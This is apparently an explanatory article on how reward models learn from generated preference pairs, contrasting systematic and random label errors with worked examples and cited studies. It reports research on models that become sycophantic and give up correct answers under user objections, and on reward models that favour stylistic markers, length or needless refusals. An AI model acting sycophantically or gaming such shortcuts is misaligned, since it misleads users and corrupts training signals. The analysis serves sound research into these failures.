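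To justify treating $R$ as a measure of quality, Liu and colleagues make a hypothesis about single tokens: a token that improves the response on the wanted attribute is likelier under the positive prompt than under the negative one. In their example, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the reply so far is "That is". The word "not" makes the reply safer, so it should be likelier under a prompt that demands ethical behavior. The word "good" should be likelier under a prompt that allows anything. Their formal version is stronger. It requires the gain in quality $Q$ from each token $y_i$ to equal the token's log ratio:

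$$Q(y_1 \ldots y_i) - Q(y_1 \ldots y_{i-1}) = \log\frac{p_+(y_i \mid x, y_1 \ldots y_{i-1})}{p_-(y_i \mid x, y_1 \ldots y_{i-1})}$$

When we add this up over the whole response, the intermediate terms cancel, so the log density ratio equals the quality of the full response minus that of an empty one. The empty response is the same for both members of a pair, so $R$ equals their difference in quality.

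This argument assumes most of its conclusion. If the positive prompt makes "Thank" more likely as the first word, "Thank" counts as an improvement under the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues assume that suitable prompts exist for every attribute, but that doesn't show that any particular pair is suitable. They concede that their assumptions may be "a little strong".

Summing over tokens also creates two practical problems. First, small differences add up in long responses. If 300 tokens are each 10% likelier under the positive prompt, together they contribute almost 29 points. Second, one very unlikely token can change the total substantially. A token with probability 0.0001 under one prompt and 0.00000001 under the other contributes 9.2 points, although neither prompt would normally produce it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes this second problem for ratios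 between two models and reduces it by weighting each token's log ratio by the token's average probability. *PromptCD* (2026) uses a similar ratio between positive and negative prompts to choose each token during generation, but only from a restricted set of candidates.

Some evidence does favor the hypothesis. Liu and colleagues also had the language model write both responses from the same prompt, then scored them with the contrasting prompts. GPT-4's preference for the response the score favored still grew with the score. Neither response came from a positive or negative prompt, so the score must have carried some information about quality itself.

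In the quality-and-marker example, DLMA can correct bad luck in sampling but not the bias in the prompts. If the positive prompt happens to produce a poor, unmarked response and the negative prompt a good, marked one, $R$ is −4.84, and relabeling the pair by the sign of $R$ corrects the error. But if the poor response has the marker and the good one doesn't, $R$ is +2.33 and the label stays wrong. Relabeling corrects 28% of the wrong labels and makes 2% of the right ones wrong, which lowers the error rate from 22% to 18%. In all the remaining errors, the label prefers a marked response to an unmarked one. A perfectly trained reward model makes the same errors, because it computes the same score.

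### Other ways of building the pairs

When labels come from model strength, $p_+$ is a stronger model and $p_-$ a weaker one. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used the log density ratio of two such models directly as a reward. It tested 221 pairings of Llama and Mistral models on RewardBench, a set of human-verified preference pairs. Accuracy was about 50% when the two models were equally good and rose as the gap between them widened. With instructions tailored to each type of request, a pair of Mistral-7B models scored 82.6%.

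A log density ratio can therefore work on text that neither model wrote, unlike the score Liu and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that many of the stronger models had already been tuned on preference data, so the ratio reflected many earlier judgments instead of one phrase in a prompt. Xu and colleagues recommend taking both models from the same family to limit unrelated differences between them, just as one would word two prompts alike.

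Best-of-$N$ sampling shows what happens when selection for quality is the only difference. One process generates $N$ responses, and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, first analyse a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw from the same process. Let $F(y)$ be the share of ordinary responses that are no better than $y$. If there are no ties and no single response is very likely, the ideal reward is approximately

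$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

This reward depends only on the response's quality and always rises with it. A stylistic marker gets no weight of its own because the same process writes both responses. These properties are guaranteed only if the judge is perfect. If the judge favors responses that contain "Thank you", the reward model learns to give them higher rewards too.

In practice, the rejected response is usually either a random one of the same $N$ candidates or the worst of them, so the two responses are no longer independent. With a perfect judge, the chosen response is always the better of the two. The loss then keeps falling as the scores move further apart, so no finite set of scores minimizes it. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the result approaches that of the simplified version as $N$ grows.

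Some generation-based labels also violate the assumption that the two responses in a pair are generated independently. In RLCD's harmlessness data, both responses depended on the same random choice of phrases. In general, no single score can then reproduce the observed posterior for every pair. Training instead finds the closest fit, as Pukdee and colleagues prove in their more general paper, and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. They warn that the Bradley-Terry model may fit poorly when the chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one.

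Filtering doesn't always change what the reward model learns. Suppose a developer drops every pair whose lengths differ by more than 100 tokens, whichever response is longer. This multiplies the probabilities of both orders, $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $a$, by the same factor, which cancels in the observed posterior. With unlimited data, the model would learn the same reward for length as it would without the filter, as long as chains of the remaining pairs linked short responses to long ones. With limited data, the filter can help by making length less useful for predicting the label.

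### Limited data and limited models

A real reward model may not learn every feature that distinguishes the two processes. The quality-and-marker example shows which feature it is likely to learn first. The table gives the lowest average loss a reward model can reach with each set of features.

| Features the reward model uses | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| Quality only | 0.605 |
| Marker only | 0.272 |
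| Both | 0.242 |

Using the marker alone achieves 93% of the possible reduction in loss, and using quality alone achieves 20%. A model that could use only one feature would therefore reduce its loss most by using the marker. Quality is also usually harder to recognize than an opening phrase, which further favors the marker. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) calls this shortcut learning and lists verbosity, sycophancy and tone among the features that reward models exploit.

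The loss adds to the problem because it pushes a pair's two scores apart less strongly as the chosen response's lead, $d$, grows. The strength of the push is $\sigma(-d)$, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal but only 0.0025 when the lead is 6 points. If style alone can create such a lead in nearly every pair, training almost stops before there is much pressure on the model to learn about quality.

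Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern in *More is Less* when they trained six language models with DPO on safety-related requests. In one set of pairs, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Yet the trained models gave seriously harmful answers to 30% to 66% of 100 test requests. When each model wrote both responses and a separate reward model picked the better one, the range was 1% to 29%.

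That comparison changes both who wrote the responses and how they were labeled. A fairer comparison still uses the reward model to judge the responses but draws them from 11 different models. All six trained models then gave more harmful answers than when they learned only from their own responses, with rates of 4% to 39%. Mixing sources can therefore increase harmful answers even when a reward model judges the responses. Wang and colleagues also tried to find the feature responsible, using pairs of human-chosen and self-written responses. The harmful-answer rate was 51% with the original pairs, 49% with average length matched, 60% with the formatting cleaned up, and 53% with relevance matched. The features that reveal the source may be ones that nobody thinks to control for.

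Making the two processes very different also leaves gaps in the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that accuracy depends on the margin (the difference between two responses' ideal scores) and on connectivity (how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter in use). In their simulations, connectivity fell when rejected responses were either extremely easy or extremely hard to tell from good ones, and low connectivity was consistently accompanied by poor accuracy.

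In best-of-$N$ data, the trade-off is that a larger $N$ widens the margins but concentrates the comparisons on fewer kinds of pair. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ beat $N = 8$ by up to 10 percentage points. On real chatbot requests, a larger $N$ never did worse, and 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ were as good as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, but the advantage disappeared with enough data. Pairing responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with responses from a 0.6-billion one, as in Olmo 3, probably involves a similar trade-off. The differences are large and easy to learn, but few pairs compare two good responses, as a reward model must when it guides an already capable language model.

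What a reward model learns also depends on its form. Razin, Lin and colleagues compared DPO's score with that of a reward model with a separate output layer in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). Both used the same data, loss and starting models, but DPO's score depended more on the exact words of a response. It usually did worse on paraphrased or translated responses, though it did as well or better on mathematics and code. DPO's score is therefore likely to pick up a marker such as "Sorry".

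## Why does systematic error distort the reward more than random error?

Random errors shrink the differences between responses' scores without changing their order, so the highest-scoring response is still likely to be a good one. Systematic errors can make particular kinds of worse response score above better ones, and anyone who picks the highest-scoring response will keep picking those kinds. A reward model can therefore be useful or misleading at the same label error rate, depending on whether the errors are random or systematic.

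### Random flips keep the order

Suppose careful judges would prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $\eta$, and a fault then flips each label with probability $\epsilon$, whatever the responses contain. Response $a$ ends up as the chosen one in two cases: the judges preferred it and the label survived, or they preferred $b$ and the label flipped. The observed posterior is therefore

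$$\eta(1-\epsilon) + (1-\eta)\,\epsilon = (1-2\epsilon)\,\eta + \epsilon$$

This is a straight line in $\eta$ that slopes upwards as long as fewer than half the labels flip. A stronger true preference therefore always gives a stronger observed one, and an even split stays even. With 22% of labels flipped, a true preference of 95% becomes 75% and one of 60% becomes 56%, so the margins shrink but the better response is still preferred.

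In the earlier quality-and-marker example, two in nine generation-based labels (22%) were wrong. A judge who cares only about quality could label the same responses instead, tossing a coin when two are equally good. If two in nine of those labels are then flipped at random, a good response beats a poor one in seven pairs out of nine, regardless of which has the marker. A reward model trained on these labels therefore gives quality a weight of $\log(7/2)$, or 1.25, the same as the model trained on the generation-based labels. But it gives the marker a weight of zero, because a marked response beats an unmarked one of equal quality half the time, both before and after the flips. The only difference between the two reward models is the 3.58 points that the generation-based one adds for the marker.

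To detect a slight preference despite random flips, a developer needs about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 3.2 times as many at this error rate. The extra pairs can make up for random flips, but more pairs with the same systematic error only help the reward model learn that error more precisely.

Random flips can still change the order of responses in some cases, because a reward model gives each response a single score instead of a separate prediction for every pair. Flips compress large gaps more than small ones, and at this error rate no observed preference can imply a gap of more than 1.25 points. Suppose the true scores of responses A, B, C and D are 4, 3.9, 2 and 0, and the data compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. After the flips, A scores 1.20 points above D. B scores 1.78 points above D, and therefore above A, because its lead over D is the sum of two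 smaller gaps that shrank less. This reversal requires a very uneven set of comparisons. If every response is compared with every other equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the responses by how often they win, and random flips do not change that ranking.

### The same error rate, unevenly spread

The generation-based labels in the example have the same average error rate as the flipped ones, but their error rate varies greatly with the marker's position. The table covers the pairs with one good response and one poor one.

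| Which response has the marker | Share of these pairs | Generation-based labels wrong | Randomly flipped labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good one | 56% | 1% | 22% |
| Both or neither | 26% | 22% | 22% |
| Only the poor one | 18% | 91% | 22% |

An error rate below 50% preserves the correct order only within the group of pairs it is measured on. In the last row, the rate is far above 50%, so the reward model learns the wrong order for those pairs.

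Pairs of equal quality also distort the reward, but the label error rate excludes them. They make up 46% of all pairs in the example. When only one response in an equal-quality pair has the marker, the generation-based label favors that response 97% of the time. These pairs are a third of the data, and they teach the reward model to value the marker even though none of their labels are wrong.

Correlated features can mislead a reward model even when every label is correct. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed every label from a fixed formula, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training pairs. On test pairs where the scores were negatively correlated, accuracy was 64.5% after training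 on uncorrelated scores and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the damage. Unlimited data would in principle separate the two features, since they were never perfectly correlated. But training with a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the original data set, already lowered accuracy on the negatively correlated pairs to 59.7%.

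Systematic errors can also be too weak to change the order of good and poor responses. If the marker in the example appeared in 50% of responses to the positive prompt and 40% of responses to the negative one, its weight would be 0.41. A good unmarked response would still outscore a poor marked one by 0.84 points, and the marker would affect the ranking only among responses of equal quality. The errors do serious damage when the marker's weight exceeds that of quality, because poor marked responses then outscore good unmarked ones.

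### What selection does to the two rewards

Developers use reward models to select responses, either by sampling several and keeping the one that scores highest or by training a language model to produce more high-scoring responses. Suppose a language model's responses are good half the time and, independently, have the marker 10% of the time. A developer samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

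With the reward learned from randomly flipped labels, the pick is poor only if all $N$ responses are poor, so the probability of a good pick is $1 - 0.5^N$. The generation-based reward ranks good marked responses first, then poor marked, good unmarked and poor unmarked ones. Its pick is good in two cases. Either the sample contains a good marked response, or it contains no marked response and at least one good one. The probability is

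$$\big(1 - 0.95^N\big) + \big(0.9^N - 0.45^N\big)$$

| Responses sampled | Good picks, random flips | Good picks, generation-based | Marked picks, generation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 34% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 75% | 81% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 96% | nearly 100% |

With four responses to choose from, about two in three samples contain no marked response, so the reward model chooses by quality. With 16, most samples contain at least one, so the choice usually depends first on the marker. Choosing from 16 responses instead of four therefore gives a slightly worse result, even though the reward model gives quality a positive weight and most of its training labels were correct.

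The recovery at 64 happens because a sample that large nearly always includes a response that is both good and marked. This assumes that the marker is independent of quality. If the marker is an opening apology that always leads into a needless refusal, every marked response is poor. If the overall shares of good and marked responses stay the same, the probability of picking a good response becomes $0.9^N - 0.4^N$. It falls from 63% with four responses to 19% with 16 and 0.1% with 64, so relying more on this reward makes the chosen responses worse.

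### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

One large part of the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct uses delta learning and another uses labels from GPT-4.1, so the two can be compared on a real system. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. After each answer they raised one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. They tested the published 7-billion-parameter model before and after DPO, then trained new versions on parts of the data.

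| Preference data used for DPO | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| All of it | 31.6% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% |
| Delta-learning pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

Blank and colleagues explain the difference with the log density ratio. In the delta-learning pairs, the ideal reward for a behavior depends on how much more common it is in Qwen3 32B's responses than in Qwen3 0.6B's. The larger model gave up 13.6% of its correct answers under pressure, while the smaller one gave up only 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20 to one. In the GPT-judged pairs, many models contributed to both sides, which makes the ratio smaller. Larger models still won more often and tended to be more sycophantic, so some of the effect remained.

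This explanation accounts for why the model trained on delta-learning pairs gave up correct answers almost three times as often as Qwen3 32B, the model that wrote its chosen responses. Imitation is unlikely to produce such a gap. When Blank and colleagues trained a version only to imitate the chosen responses in the full data set, its rate was 21.3%. Six other training methods that contrast chosen and rejected responses gave rates between 32% and 45%, so the effect isn't limited to DPO.

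They also trained versions on 15 pairings of models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the results. But some pairings don't fit this pattern. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, at 5.3% against 6.7%, so using it for the chosen responses should have lowered the trained model's rate. Instead the rate rose to 24.5%, and it fell to 6.6% when the roles were reversed. Some other difference between larger and smaller models must also affect how the trained model responds to objections.

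Training on the labels made the model more sycophantic, even though the labels mostly penalized visible sycophancy. Among 259,786 pairs, Blank and colleagues found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none of those rewarded sycophancy. They also had another language model, Sonnet 5, score how much each response agreed with the user. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen response just 10.6% of the time.

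This is also where the explanation is weakest, because the log density ratio determines the ideal reward only for the kinds of conversation in the data, and these contain almost no users objecting to correct answers. The trained model must have generalized from other features of the responses, which nobody has identified. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs whose effect on the model's internal activations most resembled the unwanted change, but sycophancy did not fall. Sycophancy rose with the amount of data, whereas random errors would have mattered less. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 delta-learning pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000.

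The delta-learning and GPT-judged pairs differ in who wrote the responses as well as in where the labels came from. Swapping the labels is a cleaner test because the responses stay the same, and it shows that the direction of the labels has a huge effect. It doesn't show that a judge would have done better on these pairs. GPT-4o agreed with about four in five labels when Geng and colleagues paired two models much closer in size. A judge would probably prefer Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's even more often, so judging the same responses might produce nearly the same data and much the same sycophancy.

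A second experiment has the same limitation. Tülu 3's original judged data lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but the rate rose to 27.0% when Blank and colleagues used the same prompts and had the two Qwen models write new responses. The measured effect also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the Olmo model gave in about 97% of the time even before DPO, which left almost no room for an increase.

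### Markers planted on purpose

Nobody knows which features of the Olmo 3 data caused the sycophancy, but an experiment that adds a known feature to the data avoids this uncertainty. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took about 700,000 preference pairs, added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses, and trained a reward model on the result. No labels changed, so the error rate stayed the same, but the phrase now appeared almost exclusively in chosen responses, which gives it a very large weight in the ideal reward.

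To test the effect, they sampled 8 or 64 new responses to each request, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and had the reward model pick the best. If the phrase didn't affect its scores, the reward model would pick responses with the phrase about as often as the phrase had been added. If 5% of responses had the phrase and the reward model scored them above all others, it would pick a response with the phrase 34% of the time from 8 responses and 96% of the time from 64. Their "robust reward model" (RRM), trained on additional pairs, favored responses with the phrase less than the ordinary reward model did.

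The additional pairs reuse responses written for other requests. A response written for the current request beats one written for a different request, and two responses that were both written for other requests tie. A response with the planted phrase therefore wins under its own request, but under another request it loses to the response written for that request. The phrase no longer predicts the label, while relevance to the request still predicts it.

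The method also reduced a bias toward longer responses that was already in the data. In about 60% of the original pairs, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one. The responses that the ordinary reward model picked as the best of 64 averaged 2,992 characters, compared with 1,770 for RRM. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although it fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on the reasoning part. The method targets features that earn a higher score whatever the request, so it may help less with a feature such as giving in to the user, which is right or wrong depending on what the user has said.

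Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, look for such features during training. They rewrite the chosen response to neutralize its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases while keeping the content, and measure how much the reward model's preference changes. The sensitivity $s$ of a pair is the average change in the score gap, plus a penalty for rewrites that reverse the preference. The pair then counts in the loss with weight

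$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

so a preference that depends on surface features has less influence.

They trained reward models on human-judged pairs and tested them on RM-Bench, whose Hard part contains pairs in which style favors the worse response. An ordinary reward model with 4 billion parameters chose correctly in 41.3% of these pairs. Random errors alone can push accuracy down towards 50%, the level of chance, but a result clearly below 50% means that the model has learned to prefer the wrong features. DynaCF raised this model's accuracy to 50.0% and that of a model with 8 billion parameters from 49.8% to 54.4%. On the Easy part, where style favors the better response, the smaller model scored about 91% with or without DynaCF.

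Computing the sensitivities only once, before training, reduced accuracy on the Hard part to 38.5%, below that of the ordinary reward model. Recomputing them more often steadily improved the result. A pair's influence on the reward model therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned, so relying on a fixed list of suspicious pairs can reduce accuracy.

### An experiment in which random noise was worse

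In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that random noise did more harm than what they call systematic shift noise. They used 8,677 training pairs that people had rated from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (it is much better). Their reward model learns a score for each response and a set of thresholds that divide the score difference into the seven ratings. They corrupted some of the ratings, either by moving each one up or down a level (shift noise) or by replacing it with a random rating (random noise), and then measured accuracy on RewardBench.

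| Ratings corrupted | Accuracy, moved by one level | Accuracy, replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every rating by one level in a random direction did no measurable harm. This noise isn't systematic in the sense used here, because the direction of each move did not depend on the responses. It also never reversed a preference. A rating of +1 could become 0 or +2, but not −1, so the noise could erase a slight preference or create one between equally rated responses, while stronger preferences kept their direction. A systematic error would, for example, always move the rating towards the longer response, which Afsharrad and colleagues did not test.

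In their results, random errors reduced accuracy when data were limited. A random rating points the wrong way three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven. Replacing half the ratings therefore reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns 7% into ties, which gives a label error rate of 23% once ties are excluded. This is almost the same rate as in the quality-and-marker example, and it lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. With unlimited data, these errors would not have changed the order of the responses. A generation-based data set with rare systematic errors could therefore be more useful than a small judged one with many random errors.

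### Judged labels have systematic errors too

People and models who read both responses can also favor the wrong features. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite a response to each of 100 requests to contain more of the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it, so that both versions in the pair had the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

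Four reward models trained on a widely used collection of preference data disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of those testing vagueness or jargon. On average across the five features, people slightly preferred responses with less of a feature (correlation −0.12), while the reward models tended to prefer responses with more of it (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list or similar structure, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Some of the structured responses were surely the right choice, since structure can make a response easier to read. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' preferences also matched people's more closely for structure than for any other feature.

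A small imbalance can have a large effect on which response scores higher. If responses with jargon win 54.4% of the time against equally good ones without it, the ideal weight of jargon is only $\log(0.544/0.456)$, or 0.18. But a reward model with that weight scores the response with jargon higher in every such pair, not just in 54.4% of them. The imbalance for structure implies a weight of 0.64, still far below the marker's weight of 3.58 in the example. That example is invented, though, and the weights in real generation-based data depend on how the developer built the pairs.

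Models used as judges have their own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the more sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. A developer who replaces generation-based labels with labels from such a judge may therefore reduce one systematic error and introduce another.

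## Why can models still improve on mislabelled pairs?

Training combines the effects of many thousands of pairs, so a model can improve if the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones and the wrong ones don't all push it in the same harmful direction. Only 54% of RLCD's harmlessness labels from LLaMA-7B were correct by Yang and colleagues' measure, yet GPT-4 preferred the language model trained with them to the untuned LLaMA-7B in 82.8% of comparisons.

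### A poor reward model and a better language model

Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to make LLaMA-7B's responses score higher. They compared the resulting model with others, including one trained only to imitate the responses to the positive prompts. GPT-4 judged 1,000 examples per comparison and people judged 200. The people used an eight-point scale, which Yang and colleagues converted into two scores that add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie.

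| Task | RLCD compared with | Human scores (RLCD, rival) | GPT-4 preferred RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Untuned LLaMA-7B | 5.44, 3.56 | 82.8% |
| Harmlessness | RLAIF | 5.62, 3.38 | 84.8% |
| Harmlessness | Imitation | 4.51, 4.49 | 69.7% |
| Helpfulness | Untuned LLaMA-7B | 6.52, 2.48 | 90.7% |
| Helpfulness | RLAIF | 5.88, 3.12 | 85.4% |
| Helpfulness | Imitation | 5.73, 3.27 | 89.5% |

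People agreed that RLCD made the model more harmless, but they saw practically no difference in harmlessness between RLCD and imitation, so the positive prompts alone could account for the gain. RLCD clearly beat imitation on helpfulness.

The reward models had poor accuracy on harmlessness. The table shows their accuracy on 2,000 human-judged pairs, alongside the scores that a separate reward model trained on human judgments gave the finished language models.

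| Source of the harmlessness labels | Reward model's accuracy | Language model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned LLaMA-7B) | – | 0.26 |
| RLAIF, 7 billion | 35.6% | 1.11 |
| RLAIF, 30 billion | 45.7% | 0.98 |
| RLCD, 7 billion | 52.4% | 1.43 |
| RLCD, 30 billion | 55.9% | 1.28 |

On helpfulness, RLAIF's reward models were also less accurate than RLCD's, at 60.6% and 66.2%. On harmlessness, the least accurate reward model disagreed with people on almost two thirds of the pairs, yet the language model trained with it still improved on a measure built from human judgments. A reward model's accuracy on such pairs is therefore a bad predictor of how reinforcement learning with it will affect a language model.

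One reason is that a reward model can improve a language model even if it does no better than chance on most pairs. Suppose it detects only whether a response declines a harmful request. In 90% of the test pairs, both responses decline or neither does, so its accuracy is 50%. In the other 10%, its accuracy is 75%. Its overall accuracy is only 52.5%, but reinforcement learning will make the language model decline harmful requests far more often, and raters will judge its responses more harmless.

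A model can learn such a feature even from labels that are 54% accurate. In 40,000 pairs, about 3,200 more labels are right than wrong. Coin flips would typically produce a difference of only about 200. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel.

The same mechanism can reward a shortcut. When Yang and colleagues wrote prompts that asked only for harmlessness, the trained model often gave irrelevant replies, but GPT-4 still judged it more harmless than the untuned model 80.8% of the time. The original prompts also mentioned helpfulness. With these prompts, GPT-4 judged the trained model's replies to the harmlessness requests more helpful as well, in 77.0% of comparisons, so bland refusals probably don't explain the whole improvement.

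### Small models teaching a larger one

Delta learning provides better evidence about the labels because Geng and colleagues changed the labels but kept the same responses. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had had no preference training, and averaged its results over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data used for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
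| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, labeled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original judged data | 63.0 |

GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of the size-based labels, yet using its labels instead made no clear difference. The scores differed by half a point, which means little because Geng and colleagues picked the best of five random seeds for their best set-up. GPT-4o's labels also had their own bias. The model trained on them wrote answers about 200 characters longer on a benchmark that penalizes length.

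The chosen responses did not need to be better than the model's own. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which wrote the chosen responses, averaged 45.8, more than 11 points below the model it helped to improve. Imitating weak responses works much less well. In a pilot study with judged pairs from older models, imitating the chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Ettinger and colleagues found a similar pattern with a strong source. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, but delta-learning pairs containing that reasoning helped.

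To test whether the direction of the labels mattered, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2. These changes are small, but a simpler experiment gave a much stronger result. The team asked Llama 3.2 3B for answers with bold section headings and built pairs in which only the number of headings was meant to differ.

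| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three headings to two ended up putting nearly every word in bold. DPO had extended the difference within the pairs far beyond anything in the data. Such extrapolation can let weak responses improve a stronger model, but it can also exaggerate a harmless-looking quirk in the pairs until it becomes a problem.

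A larger gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses helped only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 data sets from every possible pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. When the gap is small, each pair carries less information and more of the labels are wrong.

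Training on two of the data sets made the Tülu model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model. The rejected responses came from the 32-billion model in one and the 14-billion model in the other. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu model was learning to avoid good behavior, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own. More accurate labels might not have prevented this.

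Some gains may not depend on which response is labelled "chosen". In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. They tried all four combinations of right and wrong final answers in the chosen and rejected responses. Every combination, including a wrong answer preferred to a right one, raised accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%.

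Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns from the quality of the reasoning as well as from the answer. But wrong solutions are unlikely to contain better reasoning than right ones on average, so this doesn't easily explain the improvement on reversed pairs. DPO on this kind of text may help whatever the labels, although Geng and colleagues saw no such benefit in their reversed experiments. Training on the same solutions with shuffled labels would help distinguish the two explanations.

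### Why the errors can cancel

Geng and colleagues prove that learning from a weak model's advantage over a weaker one can work in logistic regression, a simple method of answering yes-or-no questions. Each question is a random point in a space with $d$ dimensions, and each model is a direction in that space. A model answers yes to the points on its side of a plane through the origin. One direction, $\theta^*$, gives the correct answer every time. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a model and $\theta^*$, the model's accuracy is

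$$1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

A student with cosine $\alpha_0$ learns from a stronger teacher with cosine $\alpha_c$ and a weaker teacher with cosine $\alpha_r$. At each point, the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's answer to the weaker teacher's. If the teachers agree, the push toward the stronger teacher's answer cancels the push away from the weaker teacher's. If they disagree, exactly one is right, and the label is wrong when the weaker teacher is right.

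Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, they disagree on 46% of points. The weaker teacher is right on 39% of those, so labels that favor the stronger teacher are wrong 39% of the time. The student can still improve by training on these labels, even though it is already more accurate than both teachers.

To see why, treat all three models as vectors of length one. Averaged over all points, training moves the student in the direction $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$. Its accuracy rises at first if this movement turns it towards $\theta^*$. Differentiating the cosine between $\theta_0 + \lambda v$ and $\theta^*$ at $\lambda = 0$ gives

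$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r) - \alpha_0 \langle \theta_0, v\rangle$$

Now write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the parts of the three models at right angles to $\theta^*$, which represent their errors. Splitting the inner product into the part along $\theta^*$ and the rest gives the condition in the theorem:

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

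The useful signal is the product of the stronger teacher's advantage, $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, and the student's room for improvement, $1-\alpha_0^2$, which is zero for a perfect student. The last term harms the student when the stronger teacher resembles the student's errors more than the weaker teacher does, because moving towards the stronger teacher then makes those errors worse. If the weaker teacher resembles them more, the term becomes negative and helps the student.

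In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are almost at right angles, so their inner product is close to zero. In the example, the useful signal is $0.279 \times 0.345$, or about 0.096. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the other term is typically about $0.59/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.013 in 2,000 dimensions. Geng and colleagues calculate, more cautiously, that at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student when $d$ exceeds 2,000.

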